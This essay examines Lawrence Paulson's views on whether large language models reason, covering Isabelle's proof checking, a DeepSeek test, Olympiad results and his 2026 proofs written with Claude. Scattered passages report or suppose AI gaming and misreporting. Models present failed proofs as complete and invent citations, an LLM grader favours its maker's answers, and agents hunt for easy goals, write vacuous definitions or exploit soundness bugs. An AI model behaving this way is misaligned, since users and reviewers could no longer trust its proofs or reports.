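# Lawrence Paulson on whether large language models reason

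## Paulson's work and his standard of proof before ChatGPT

Lawrence Paulson is an emeritus professor of computational logic at the University of Cambridge. He created Isabelle, a proof assistant, which is a program in which a person writes a mathematical proof in a formal language and the computer checks every step. Since 2023 he has also written about large language models (LLMs), the programs behind ChatGPT and its rivals, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Whether such programs reason is disputed. Paulson did not flatly state in his papers and posts up to 2023 that they cannot, so the label of sceptic, which some people give him, fits only loosely. He did set out a strict view of what a proof is, and he still held it when he gave the DeepSeek model a small test in July 2025 and when he worked with Anthropic's Claude in 2026.

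### From LCF to Isabelle

According to Paulson's CV, he was born in Philadelphia in 1955 and studied mathematics at Caltech. There he heard N. G. de Bruijn lecture on AUTOMATH, an early language for writing mathematics that a machine could check. After a Stanford doctorate on generating compilers, he moved to Britain in February 1982 to work with Robin Milner and Mike Gordon on Edinburgh LCF (Logic for Computable Functions). The logic soon went out of use, but the system's architecture survived. Users could write their own proof-finding programs in ML, a full programming language, but a protected core kept them from proving 0 = 1 "no matter how hard they tried", as Paulson (2022) recalls in *Memories*.

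Paulson rebuilt the system as Cambridge LCF, and much of his code went into another prover, HOL. He helped design Standard ML and wrote a textbook on it. Isabelle followed in 1986. He was its only developer until 1990, when Tobias Nipkow's group in Munich began to take on a growing share of the work. Most people now use it with higher-order logic, a combination called Isabelle/HOL. Paulson's home page lists what he did with it, including work on cryptographic protocols and, in 2013, the first machine-assisted formalisation of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

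In his retrospective *50 years of proof assistants* (2025), Paulson writes that in 1985 the wider computer science community regarded the field as a joke. By 2017 he was a Fellow of the Royal Society and had European funding for ALEXANDRIA, a six-year project to find out how much modern mathematics Isabelle could handle. He retired from lecturing in 2024.

### How Isabelle checks a proof

Take the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. On paper the proof is one line: if m = 2a and n = 2b, then m + n = 2(a + b). In Isabelle it can look like this:

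```
lemma
  fixes m n :: int
  assumes "even m" and "even n"
  shows "even (m + n)"
proof -
  obtain a where "m = 2 * a" using ‹even m› by blast
  obtain b where "n = 2 * b" using ‹even n› by blast
  have "m + n = 2 * (a + b)"
    using ‹m = 2 * a› ‹n = 2 * b› by simp
  then show "even (m + n)" by simp
qed
```

The first four lines are the formal statement. Everything from "proof" to "qed" is the proof script. This is a structured proof, meaning the intermediate claims are written out in full and a person can follow them. The words after "by" name the automatic methods that must justify each claim.

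Only the kernel, a small part of the program, can declare a theorem proved. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, explains that Milner made "theorem" a protected data type in the programming language. Its starting values are the axioms, and only the rules of inference can produce new values. The method "simp" therefore has to build the equation m + n = 2(a + b) out of permitted steps, such as substituting 2a for m and multiplying out the bracket. Changing one character, so that the line reads m + n = 2 * (a * b), makes Isabelle report an error there.

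The kernel performs the steps without recording them, because in the 1970s whole proofs filled up the memory. It therefore leaves no certificate for an independent program to check, so a sceptic must trust the kernel. A soundness bug is a fault that lets a proof assistant accept a false statement as a theorem.

A perfect kernel would still leave a good deal unchecked, including whether "even" means what a reader takes it to mean. If somebody defined "even" as "a multiple of 4", the same argument would work with 4 in place of 2, and Isabelle would certify a theorem whose wording looked exactly as before. Paulson says of faulty definitions and statements that "if they are wrong, the proofs mean nothing". His remedy is to combine the kernel with a readable script, so that a reader who comes across m = 4 * a can see that something is wrong without trusting any software.

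Isabelle separates finding a proof from checking it, and lets users draw on many sources to find one. Sledgehammer, a tool from Paulson's group, sends a goal to several outside automatic provers and turns whatever they find into a step that Isabelle checks. Users can also add their own search programs, and Paulson (2017), in *Computational Logic*, notes that such code "does not compromise correctness". If a goal is too hard for the automatic provers, the user proposes an intermediate claim and tries again on the two smaller steps. An LLM can serve as another source of suggestions without any change to the kernel.

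### Proof in theory and in practice

Human proofs rarely meet this standard. Paulson and nine others wrote a joint article on the subject, *Mathematical Proof Between Generations* (Bayer, Benzmüller and colleagues, 2022). They sign their own sections and openly disagree, so only the last section gives Paulson's own view. In the first, the mathematician Dierk Schleicher contrasts the formal definition of a proof, a derivation of the conclusion from axioms by fixed rules, with the practical one, a sequence of arguments "that convinces an educated reader". Mathematicians connect the two by supposing that the author could fill in every missing step if asked.

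Schleicher gives the example of a 1970 theorem by Noel Baker about complex functions, which stood for half a century before anyone noticed that a key step was false. By then other papers depended on it, and some authors had used the faulty method to prove new results. Efim Zelmanov, another contributor, is not persuaded by the proposal to have computers check proofs. He thinks the purpose of a proof is understanding, and if a computer approved a proof in which he saw no big ideas, he would keep thinking about the problem.

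Paulson's section is mostly about practical problems: formal notation is ugly, the libraries have gaps, and obvious facts, such as the continuity of some function, can take too much work to prove. He then discusses mechanising mathematical intuition, the knowledge that tells a mathematician that a claim can't be right as it stands. Formalisation had taught him that published proofs often contain errors while the theorems themselves are generally correct, so mathematicians must be perceiving truths that they cannot always argue for properly. He wrote that the task of giving a computer that ability "will remain open for the next generation or two."

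That cautious forecast concerns machines' intuition and places no limit on their capacity to derive things. The 2022 text does not mention LLMs. The nearest thing to a general prediction comes from Kevin Buzzard, who called computer proofs of hard mainstream conjectures "science fiction right now". When Bayer and colleagues published the article in January 2024, Paulson left his forecast unchanged. Buzzard kept his line but added that training models such as ChatGPT to write Lean, a rival proof assistant's language, "may turn out to be decisive".

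Paulson's distrust of arguments that merely read well predates LLMs and came from reading human work. ALEXANDRIA gave him plenty of first-hand evidence of human error. The research mathematicians he hired formalised results in number theory, combinatorics and algebraic geometry. In *Large-Scale Formal Proof for the Working Mathematician*, Paulson (2023) reports that they succeeded with everything they attempted, and that the main difficulties were mistakes and omissions in the published proofs. His student Chelsea Edmonds found an argument that certain probabilities were "clearly independent", so that one could multiply them. But the multiplication rule is the definition of independence, so the argument had assumed what it needed to show.

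Paulson set out his standard most fully in August 2023, nine months after the release of ChatGPT, in a blog post that doesn't mention chatbots. *When is a computer proof a proof?* (Paulson, 2023) adopts three criteria from a paper by Katia Parshina: a proof should be convincing, a person should be able to survey it, and it should be possible to formalise it. A proof in Isabelle is already formal, so it meets the third criterion. It is convincing because the machine allows no handwaving. Whether a person can survey it depends on how it is written, and Paulson concedes that the great majority of formal proofs are not legible.

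Paulson calls a 200-terabyte computer proof about colouring the whole numbers "without doubt a mathematical proof", although nobody will ever read it and the solver that produced it had no insight into numbers. He did not count the mass of calculation supporting the Riemann hypothesis, then unproved, as proof. So he judges the finished argument, regardless of where it came from. It follows, though he does not say so in the post, that a proof written by an LLM would count once the kernel had passed it and a person had checked that the statement was the intended one.

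### Fluent text and the two senses of "reasoning"

An LLM has no counterpart to the kernel. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far; the program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Further training, which often rewards correct answers, raises the share of valid arguments, but nothing in the procedure tests whether a line follows from the lines before it. The equations m + n = 2(a + b) and m + n = 2(a * b) both look like algebra. A well-trained model will nearly always write the right one here, but on less familiar problems it may produce a hallucination, fluent text that is false or invented, in the same assured tone.

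"Reasoning" here can mean producing arguments that hold up when somebody checks them, or reaching those arguments by inference instead of by recalling text. Isabelle can check the first for formal proofs but not the second, because its kernel accepts a valid proof whether it is memorised or new. Paulson's 2023 criteria concern whether an argument holds up, and leave open how its author, human or not, arrived at it.

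### Machine learning before the chatbots

By then Paulson had some experience of machine learning. He co-authored *Applying machine learning to the problem of choosing a heuristic* (2014), which used a learned model to choose a rule of thumb for ordering the variables in a standard computer algebra method. In September 2020 he gave a keynote lecture on machine learning and the formalisation of mathematics.

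That same year he was the last of four authors on *IsarStep* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2020), a direct test of neural networks. *IsarStep* removed one intermediate claim from each of a set of human-written Isabelle proofs and tested whether a network could restore it. For instance, in the usual proof that √2 is irrational, the network would be given 2b² = a² and the later line a = 2c, and would have to supply "a is even". Users give Sledgehammer this kind of hint when it fails to find a proof. The networks were trained on 820,000 such examples and tested on 5,000 new ones. They were far smaller than today's LLMs, and the larger ones took 72 hours to train on four graphics processors.

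The best network restored the exact claim in 22.8% of cases, or 27.6% when different claims that automatic provers could confirm were also counted. It scored 61.8 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap, and 58.2% of its outputs were well-formed Isabelle statements. Fewer than half of those well-formed statements, then, either matched the exact claim or were confirmed by the provers, though the provers may have missed some good ones. Li and colleagues describe the wrong answers as plausible and usually copied from parts of the question.

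They nevertheless concluded that neural models "can capture non-trivial mathematical reasoning", and they meant more than that the models scored well. Part of their case is good. They had removed from the training data every example whose missing claim also appeared in the held-out data, so the network could not have stored the answer word for word. They also tried a small variation. Given that A is a subset of B, and asked for a step towards "x is in B", the network produced "x is in A", which is correct. When they reversed the subset relation, it instead repeated the goal, which was the only answer that still worked. This looks like inference, although it is a single example of a very common pattern.

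Another of their arguments is weaker. Accuracy fell to 14.6% when they removed the labels marking each given statement's role, and they took this as a sign that the network did more than match patterns. But a pattern-matcher would also do worse without those labels. The practical gain was small. The network's suggestions closed 61 of the about 3,000 gaps in the test set that the automatic provers could not close alone.

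Three years later Paulson was more hopeful. The original plan for ALEXANDRIA included offering users ready-made pieces of proof, but he admits he had "no idea how" to do it, since a program would have to come up with intermediate claims. In his 2023 report on the project, he wrote that advances in machine learning had transformed the prospects. Language models produce plausible text, and when the text is an Isabelle proof, Isabelle can check it at once. Albert Jiang, a student in his group, was already working with Wenda Li and others on models that drafted proof outlines and picked out useful lemmas. Paulson could also envisage autoformalisation, in which an AI translates ordinary mathematical prose into a formal proof. He thought Isabelle's legible language would make this easier, because the formal proof can follow the structure of the prose. He expected "solid gains through machine learning"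 within a few years.

In the same report, Paulson explained that formal proofs ought to be readable because a proof has to convince mathematicians, and passing a computer's check does not achieve that. Computers, he wrote, "even in this age of clever chatbots, are not sentient". This is the one early remark of his that sounds like a dismissal, but it concerns a proof's audience, and it would be a stretch to quote it as a verdict on whether a chatbot can reason.

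## Fluent answers and a first test, 2023 to 2025

Little that Paulson wrote about LLMs has turned up from the two years after his report on ALEXANDRIA. In January 2026, the dozens of tags on his blog, *Machine Logic*, still included none for AI or language models. His research group was more active in this area, and the ALEXANDRIA project's web page points to two of its systems. Thor combines a language model with Sledgehammer, which chooses the lemmas. Draft, Sketch, and Prove turns an informal proof into a formal outline and uses automatic provers to fill the gaps.

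### The DeepSeek test

Paulson tried a chatbot himself on 9 July 2025 and described the trial the next day in a message to an Isabelle mailing list. Another subscriber quoted the whole message in a reply, *DeepSeek experiment* (humamalhusaini, 2025). Paulson used the free version of DeepSeek, a Chinese company's chatbot, for what he called "a little experiment". He gave it the header of a theorem (the formal statement without the proof) and asked for the same statement about a more general kind of space.

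The theorem is about shears, which slide each point sideways by an amount that depends on its height. For example, the shear that sends (x, y) to (x + y, y) moves the corners of the unit square, (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), to (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 1). The square becomes a leaning parallelogram, but its base and height are still 1, so its area is too. Paulson's theorem covers boxes in any number of dimensions. Adding coordinate n to coordinate m, while leaving the other coordinates unchanged, produces a region with a well-defined volume equal to that of the box.

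The header has to assume that m and n are different, because adding a coordinate to itself would double it and stretch the unit square into a rectangle of area 2. It also assumes that the box is not empty and that the n-th coordinate of its lower corner, a, is not negative. The theorem is true without these last two conditions, which presumably make the proof easier.

In the original, points have the type real^'n, so each point is a family of real numbers, one for each label in a fixed index set. Paulson wanted the type 'a::euclidean_space, which also covers the complex numbers, pairs of real numbers and other finite-dimensional spaces with an inner product. This type has a finite set of perpendicular vectors of length 1, called Basis, instead of labelled coordinates. The inner product of a point with a basis vector gives the coordinate in that direction. In the plane the basis vectors are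 (1, 0) and (0, 1). The inner product of (3, 5) with (1, 0) is 3, and shearing (3, 5) gives 8 · (1, 0) + 5 · (0, 1), or (8, 5).

| | Original header | General header |
|---|---|---|
| m and n are | index labels | vectors |
| Coordinate m of x | `x$m` | `x ∙ m` |
| Building a point | `χ i. …` | a sum over Basis of coordinate times basis vector |
| Condition on the corner a | `0 ≤ a$n` | `0 ≤ a ∙ n` |
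| New assumptions | | `m ∈ Basis`, `n ∈ Basis` |

The last row takes some thought because a vector, unlike an index label, doesn't pick out a coordinate unless it is a basis vector. Without the assumption about n, the general theorem is false. If m = (1, 0) and n = (1, 1), which isn't in Basis, the inner product of (x, y) with n is x + y, so the map sends (x, y) to (2x + y, y) and the unit square ends up with area 2. In his opening query, Paulson told DeepSeek to replace the two pieces of coordinate notation and did not mention extra assumptions.

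Paulson found DeepSeek's first attempt "almost right but clunky", and it referred to something non-standard. After "pushing it a little further", he got a header with both new assumptions that was correct as far as he could tell. He reported that Isabelle accepted it. He remembered once spending most of an hour doing the same job himself.

Isabelle's acceptance means less here than it would for a proof. When a user enters a header, Isabelle checks that the formulas are grammatical and the types fit together. The user must still supply a proof before the kernel accepts the statement as a theorem. Isabelle would also have accepted the false version, which leaves out the assumption about n, because (1, 1) has the right type. The word "correct" therefore rested on Paulson's own reading of the statement. He was right, since a shear along two different basis vectors preserves volume, but the test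 shows only a good translation of a statement, not a proof.

The new header was correct, but Paulson was less impressed by the commentary. It contained "quantities of plausible sounding narrative", including praise for the new version as more abstract and elegant. In his 2023 report plausible text had been a good thing because Isabelle could check it at once, but Isabelle can't check this kind of praise. Paulson quoted a sample without going through it, and part of it is nearly backwards. DeepSeek's text describes the new header as "more type-safe", partly because nobody need worry about index bounds. The type already took care of those in the old header, whereas the new one needs two explicit assumptions to constrain m and n.

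Paulson's impression was that DeepSeek "was grabbing material from a variety of places" for the header. He named one, an entry on ordinary differential equations in the Archive of Formal Proofs, Isabelle's public collection of users' proofs. He also searched for the word "elegant", which wasn't in that entry and occurred only 42 times in the Archive and the Isabelle distribution combined. A user called humamalhusaini replied with a complaint that most LLMs take in material from anywhere, whatever its licence.

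This is the closest Paulson came in these years to addressing the second sense of reasoning, whether a model infers its answer or recalls it. His evidence is slight, and he offered it as an impression. The word count is evidence only about the commentary, whose style could have come from anywhere on the web. The Archive may well have supplied the idiom of summing over Basis, but a person or a model still had to adapt it to this theorem. DeepSeek might have reproduced Paulson's earlier version if that version was in a public library, and he did not say whether it was.

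He did not ask for the proof, which was "long and complicated", and wrote that he "would be surprised if it could get that right". He was doubting one free chatbot on one proof, and the rest of his message was fairly positive. He had seen Claude Sonnet 4 "swallow entire Isabelle codebases and summarise them", and he thought such tools might already be useful for tasks like finding duplicate material.

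### Invented lemmas and invented citations

Paulson didn't say what the "non-standard" thing in the first attempt was. It may have been a real name from a library he wasn't using, or a hallucination. Chatbots were already known to invent names. On a forum for users of Lean, Anand (2023) reported in *hallucination* that when ChatGPT failed at proofs in Coq, another proof assistant, it was most often because it had made up lemmas from the library. A year later, in *Simple but hard puzzler for LLMs*, Ericson (2024) gave five chatbots a simple theorem about lists. All five got it wrong, and most invented theorems from Mathlib, Lean's main library.

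Library names follow conventions, so they can be guessed. The two facts in Paulson's theorem are called measurable_shear_interval and measure_shear_interval, and anyone who has seen those could come up with measure_shear_ball. An LLM gives a name that follows the conventions a high probability, whether or not anybody has proved such a lemma. A shortage of training data makes wrong guesses more likely. *IsarStep*'s small networks were succeeded by models that had far more text to learn from, but little of it was Isabelle. *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022), whose authors include Albert Jiang and Wenda Li of Paulson's group, puts the whole Archive at only 180 megabytes. In one of its examples, Codex, an OpenAI model for writing programs, used the expression "linear f" as though Isabelle already had a concept of that name. Libraries also change, and Ericson suspected that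 a reorganisation of Lean's list theorems in the previous 18 months had led the chatbots to make mistakes.

A proof assistant catches an invented lemma with almost no extra work. It must look up a lemma's name before using it, and it stops with an error if no such lemma exists. *IsabeLLM* (2026), a program that connects Isabelle to an LLM, classifies these build errors as "Undefined Fact/Method" and removes the offending names before trying again. If the name exists but the lemma is about something else, the lookup succeeds but the proof step usually fails. If the step succeeds anyway, the lemma was good enough. A system like Thor avoids much of this problem because Sledgehammer picks from existing lemmas.

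Isabelle guards less well against mistakes in statements than in proofs. If a model writes the assumption "tame f" and no library defines "tame", Isabelle treats the unknown word as a variable that can stand for any property, and raises no error. (Paulson's header relies on the same convention, since it uses b, m and n without declaring them.) The mistake will probably come out later, when nobody can prove the theorem from an assumption with no content, but someone who checks only that Isabelle accepts the header will miss it.

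Ordinary prose has no built-in check that a cited work exists. A course page from York University (2025) gives the example of three popular models, each asked for the title of the computer scientist Adam Kalai's dissertation. None got the title or the year right. A wrong title is as grammatical as the right one, and a document with a false reference still prints normally. A reader or a program could search a catalogue to confirm that a work exists, but somebody must then read it to see whether it supports the claim.

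Invented references turn up in mathematics as well, where they can replace the hard part of a proof. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues tested LLMs on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad in *Proof or Bluff* (2025), and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro often cited theorems that do not seem to exist, mostly on problems it could not solve. All four of its attempts at the sixth problem cited works that the graders could not find. Petrov and colleagues suspect that Google had trained the model with internet access, and that without that access it produced convincing citations where it would otherwise have searched.

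### Two Olympiads

The Olympiad has six problems, each worth 7 points, and all require proofs. Petrov and colleagues gave models the problems within hours of their release in March 2025, so that the solutions could not have been in the training data. Each model tried every problem four times. Four experienced competitors marked the solutions, two per problem.

Petrov and colleagues tested eleven models. Seven scored between 0.9 and 2.0 points out of 42, averaging about 1.5, and one of their 168 solutions earned full marks. The other four did better: 12.6 for DeepSeek's May 2025 model, 10.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 9.1 for OpenAI's o3 and 8.0 for its o4-mini. These four were added after the first round of grading, which is why people who discussed the test early on cited averages under 2 points. Of the four, only Gemini was released before the problems were, so leakage is harder to rule out for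 the other three scores.

How the models failed matters more for Paulson's subject than their low scores. Human contestants who can't solve a problem generally know it, but the models nearly always presented their answers as complete solutions. The graders single out only two attempts, both by o3, that admitted failure. The most common faults were in the logic. A solution would describe a crucial step as trivial, or assert that a pattern held in all cases after checking a few small ones. Algebra and arithmetic were mostly correct. Petrov and colleagues also tried using three LLMs as graders and gave them a correct solution and a marking scheme. Two of them graded very badly. For example, o3-mini gave 23.8 points to a set of answers that the human judges had given 1.2. The third, o4-mini, came closer to the human marks but favoured answers from OpenAI's own models.

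A smaller example from the same spring shows that a bad proof can look convincing. Lean users were discussing chatbots' attempts to prove a textbook fact, that a sequentially compact metric space is compact (Morrison and Nash, 2025). Kim Morrison noted that Gemini 2.5 at first seemed to have a correct proof, since it relied on a true theorem. When asked to prove that theorem, Gemini relied on the fact it had set out to prove. Chelsea Edmonds had found the same kind of error in a published human paper. Isabelle's kernel would have rejected it. Oliver Nash thought the most promising approaches to automatic theorem proving included a proof checker such as Lean, and Paulson's work suggests the same.

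On 19 July 2025, nine days after Paulson's email, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Willison (2025) quotes the announcement, by OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. The model worked under the contestants' rules, in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Two days later, Google DeepMind reported a gold-medal score for a version of Gemini. According to Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, it solved five problems and scored 35 points out of 42, and the contest's own coordinators graded its work. Willison (2025), in a post with the same title as Luong and Lockhart's, noted that OpenAI's model had the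 same score on the same five problems.

This was reasoning in the first sense of the word, arguments that hold up when checked, at a level that few people reach. The problems were new, so the models cannot have recalled finished solutions, though they may have known the techniques. Paulson could not have tried either system that month. The models then open to the public, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, missed even the bronze-medal mark on the same problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems*. The proofs were in prose, so people had to do the checking that a kernel does for a formal proof.

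No comment by Paulson from these years has turned up on either Olympiad, invented citations or AI companies' publicity. He had an obvious chance to discuss them in *50 years of proof assistants*, published on 5 December 2025. It begins by attacking public claims about technology made by "crackpots", Peter Thiel among them, who think science has stagnated. It closes with a forecast that formal verification will become as ordinary as the smartphone in the decade to 2035, because people will regard more and more software as too important to develop in any other way. The forecast doesn't mention AI as either a help or a threat. Paulson adds in a postscript that he has related what he personally knows, which may be the only reason for the omission.

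## Working with Claude in Isabelle, early 2026

Paulson left AI out of his December 2025 retrospective, but on 8 April 2026 he gave a whole talk about it, *AI and Isabelle*, at AITPM's *Workshop on AI and Theorem Provers in Mathematics* (2026). He described a series of experiments in which Anthropic's Claude had written Isabelle proofs for him, then asked what people should do with such proofs.

### A topology textbook

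The slides begin with the slogan "Autoformalisation is solved", in quotation marks, and a project by Josef Urban of the University of Gothenburg. *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks* (Urban, 2026) describes how he set coding agents to formalise James Munkres's *Topology*, a standard university textbook, on 21 November 2025. By 4 January they had produced 160,000 lines of formal mathematics. About 130,000 of these came in the last two weeks and cost him roughly $100 in subscription fees. The model was mostly ChatGPT 5.2. The proof checker was Chad Brown's Megalodon, which few people use, so the model's training data can't have included much text in Megalodon's language.

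Urban mostly left the agent alone. A script monitored the terminal, and whenever nothing had changed for 60 seconds, it resent a prompt to reread a file of rules and carry on. He thinks it did this between 1,000 and 2,000 times.

Paulson wrote that autoformalisation "may become quite easy and ubiquitous in 2026". He also reported that the models at first sometimes wrote a stub or a special case where the book had a general definition or statement. Gaps also remained in the proofs. *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* (Bryant, Huerta y Munive and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Isabelle version with no gaps. ChatGPT started that version and Claude Opus 4.6 finished it on 3 April, five days before Paulson's talk. It has 85,472 lines and 806 proved results, and no person wrote any of the code.

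### The agent and the checker

An agent is an LLM that acts in a loop: it runs tools, reads the results and tries again. Paulson's tools came from Hanno Becker and Dominic Mulligan at Amazon Web Services, who had written a plug-in that lets an agent edit and check proofs inside Isabelle's usual editor. The loop goes like this:

1. The agent reads the goal, along with any source the user supplies, and writes a proof or an outline of one. In an outline it can put the word "sorry" wherever a justification is missing, and Isabelle will accept that step provisionally.
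2. Isabelle checks the text and returns its errors and any goals that are still open.
3. The agent reads this output and repairs the failing step, splits it into smaller claims or tries another route.
4. The loop ends when no errors and no "sorry" remain, or when the user stops it.

When the model cites a lemma that doesn't exist, Isabelle reports the unknown name and the agent tries something else, which uses up one turn of the loop. The model's guesses can be unreliable because the kernel rejects the bad ones, but enough of them must be good for the loop to make progress.

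In the Isabelle topology project, the agent had to start by putting "sorry" at every step. Sledgehammer then tried to fill all the gaps in one pass, and the agent broke up any steps Sledgehammer couldn't prove. Urban imposed this rule because the models kept inserting automatic methods that ran for minutes without result. In the Claude phase, a script sent 635 of the 764 prompts. A person typed the other 129, of which 59 were corrections, some because the agent was hunting for easy goals.

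Paulson worked more closely with Claude. On the harder jobs, he watched for wrong turns and cancelled them, gave hints, or did part of the proof himself. When Claude was "almost there", he ran Sledgehammer for it.

### The experiments

A topological space has open sets but no distances. Urysohn's metrisation theorem gives conditions under which some distance function produces exactly those open sets. Paulson got a proof by pasting in LaTeX, the source code of typeset mathematics, a few lines at a time. Bryant and colleagues add that he was following Munkres's proof with Claude Opus 4.6, that the work took about two and a half hours, and that the agent eventually finished without him. The proof has 275 lines, against 1,196 in the Isabelle topology project and 2,174 in Megalodon, mostly because Paulson's version uses concepts and lemmas already in Isabelle's library, whereas Urban's agents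 had defined their own concepts.

The Ramsey number R(3,6) = 18 was "much harder". In any group of 18 people there are either three who all know each other or six who are all strangers, and with 17 people this can fail. To prove the second part, one gives a network of 17 points with no three all linked and no six all unlinked. Paulson's source gave it as a diagram, and he didn't try to get Claude to read it. The difficulty in this part was reading the diagram, since a computer given the network as a list of links only needs to check 680 triples and 12,376 sets of six. The full theorem is also within Claude's reach. Urban mentions that Zar Goertzel finished a full Lean proof of it with Claude Code in late 2025, in about 13,000 lines.

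A triangle's nine-point circle passes through the midpoints of its sides. By Feuerbach's theorem, this circle touches the incircle, which fits inside the triangle, and the three excircles, each of which touches one side and the extensions of the other two. Paulson was porting a proof of the theorem to Isabelle from a 214-line file for another proof assistant, HOL Light. HOL Light scripts are lists of commands that mostly leave out the intermediate goals. Claude needed hints, including the goals that HOL Light displays as it runs.

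The port came to nearly 1,500 lines. *Feuerbach's Theorem* (Paulson, 2026) explains part of the growth. Sliding and turning the triangle until one corner is at (0, 0) and one side lies along the x-axis makes the algebra easier without changing any distances. HOL Light does this automatically, but Claude had to spell it out in Isabelle. The rest of the growth was verbose and needless calculation. Working mostly by hand, Paulson cut the proof to 900 lines by the time of the talk and to under 750 by the time he published it in May.

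Paulson and Claude worked together on a formal proof of the isoperimetric theorem, which says that of all closed curves with the same length, the circle encloses the largest area. For example, a square with perimeter 4 has area 1, while a circle with circumference 4 has area 4/π, or about 1.27. The proof needs what Paulson calls mountains of library material, and he had to guide Claude throughout.

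Claude also proved some elementary group theory without a source text. Paulson liked that it chose natural names, wrote readable structured proofs, and replaced real^N with the more general 'a::euclidean_space, a change he had needed to coax out of DeepSeek nine months earlier. But he complained that the proofs were far too fine-grained and ran to thousands of lines, often repeating the same argument.

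### "I have no idea whether it is correct"

Paulson worried most about the port that went most smoothly, that of the fair game theorem. Under this theorem, also called the optional stopping theorem, a player can't beat a fair game by choosing when to quit. Suppose a player bets £1 on each toss of a fair coin, and stops when £1 ahead or after three tosses. The player ends £1 up with probability 5/8, £1 down with probability 2/8 and £3 down with probability 1/8, so the average is 5/8 − 2/8 − 3/8 = 0. Without the limit on tosses, the player is certain to get £1 ahead eventually, and the theorem fails.

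Claude translated the theorem from Lean, along with the two library files it needed. The translation took hours and was fully automatic. On the slide, Paulson writes "I have no idea whether it is correct" and adds that correctness is crucial.

This sounds odd, given that Isabelle had checked the proof. He doesn't explain it on the slide, but he had already warned that a proof means nothing if the statement is wrong, and nobody had yet read this statement to see whether it was the fair game theorem. Claude might have put the limit on the tosses in the wrong place, or translated a Lean definition into a weaker one.

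Paulson later polished the port manually and published it on 12 June as *Fair Games Theorem* (Paulson 2026). In the accompanying document, he matches the main results to their Lean counterparts so that readers can compare them. The Isabelle version covers only real-valued games, as Paulson says in the abstract, while part of the Lean version is more general. The document introduces only one new definition and takes the others from existing libraries. So the remark describes the port as it stood in April, when it was still unread, and isn't a judgment of Claude's translation.

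### How a checked proof can mislead

A bad definition does the most damage when it contradicts itself. Suppose somebody wants to formalise countdowns, such as 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0 and so on, and writes:

```
definition countdown :: "(nat ⇒ nat) ⇒ bool"
  where "countdown f ⟷ (∀i. f (Suc i) < f i)"
```

The formula meant to define a countdown requires every term to be smaller than the one before it, because the author forgot to let the sequence stop at zero. Whole numbers can't go down for ever, so no sequence satisfies the definition. Isabelle will therefore let a user prove that every countdown starts at 7, and also that no countdown starts at 7. Both theorems are vacuously true because there are no countdowns, and the kernel is working properly in accepting them. An agent told to keep going until the errors stop may well write a definition like this, since it makes every goal easy to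 prove. One defence is to try to prove that at least one countdown exists, which would fail here and expose the mistake.

Real slips are usually less drastic. People reviewing the Isabelle topology project found that its definition of a topology on X did not require the open sets to lie inside X. The definition therefore allows a proof that {1} is open in a space whose only point is 0. Bryant and colleagues judge that no proved theorem is wrong as a result. A theorem that assumes the loose definition still covers every genuine topology, but a theorem that concludes that something is a topology proves less than it seems to.

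The reviewers also found theorems that stated less than their labels suggested. The one labelled Lemma 23.1 only unfolds the definition of connectedness, while Munkres's Lemma 23.1 is a different result. The formal Theorem 19.1 omits the clause that distinguishes the product topology from the box topology.

The same thing happens in published research. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Kevin Buzzard's blog, describes the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, many with Lean code. According to a passage of the post quoted by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), the Lean code for around 38 of 290 formalised papers doesn't even state the main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. Even a correct formal theorem may not show that the accompanying written proof is correct. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli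 and Hansen (2026) argue that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper doesn't correspond to the written argument.

Soundness bugs are rarer, but one turned up in Lean that summer. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) describes how Ramana Kumar exploited a bug in Lean's kernel to "prove" the Collatz conjecture false. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. Nanoda, an independent checker, also accepted the proof. Paulson says he isn't gloating, since Isabelle has had soundness bugs of its own.

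### Should anyone read the proofs?

In his talk, Paulson compared machine-written proofs with the output of compilers, which translate a programmer's code into instructions for the processor. When compilers arrived in the 1950s, people ran the resulting code without looking at it. Paulson gave four reasons not to treat Claude's proofs the same way.

- Programming languages are precise, whereas mathematical texts contain gaps and errors.
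- Machine code is unreadable, but formal proofs don't have to be.
- An LLM might exploit a soundness bug.
- People want more from a proof than "computer says OK".

Urban's project ran into a gap in Munkres's proof of the Tietze extension theorem. The proof, in section 35, relies on facts about convergence that the book doesn't cover until section 43. The agent first tried to follow the book's order and wrote out twelve terms of an infinite series one at a time. This took about 6,000 lines that the final proof doesn't need. It then gave up and moved the later material forward. A compiler never has to make a choice like that. But the agent couldn't skip the gap, because the kernel would have rejected the proof, so the episode is a better reason to tidy proofs than to distrust them. Imprecision is more dangerous in a statement than in a proof, because the kernel can't detect that the agent has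 resolved it wrongly.

Paulson concluded that people must inspect machine-generated proofs and make them readable. His next slide recommends Isabelle for this, so the argument is partly promotional, but the Feuerbach port shows that such proofs can be cleaned up.

It also shows how much work cleaning takes. The best case for leaving proofs unread starts from their length. Armstrong (2026), in *Autoformalization is now very easy*, reports formalising one theorem about fluid flow in about 48 hours and 414,000 lines. At five seconds a line, reading it would take 575 hours, and Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is about thirty times longer. On this view, people should give their limited attention to the kernel, which every proof shares, and to the statements and definitions, which are short. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, took this view in the abstract of his talk at the workshop, calling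 readable specifications the foundation of trust. Bernstein (2026) had observed in February that people with enough confidence in their proof checker were already letting LLMs write the proofs. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, accordingly advise mathematicians to learn to read Lean statements.

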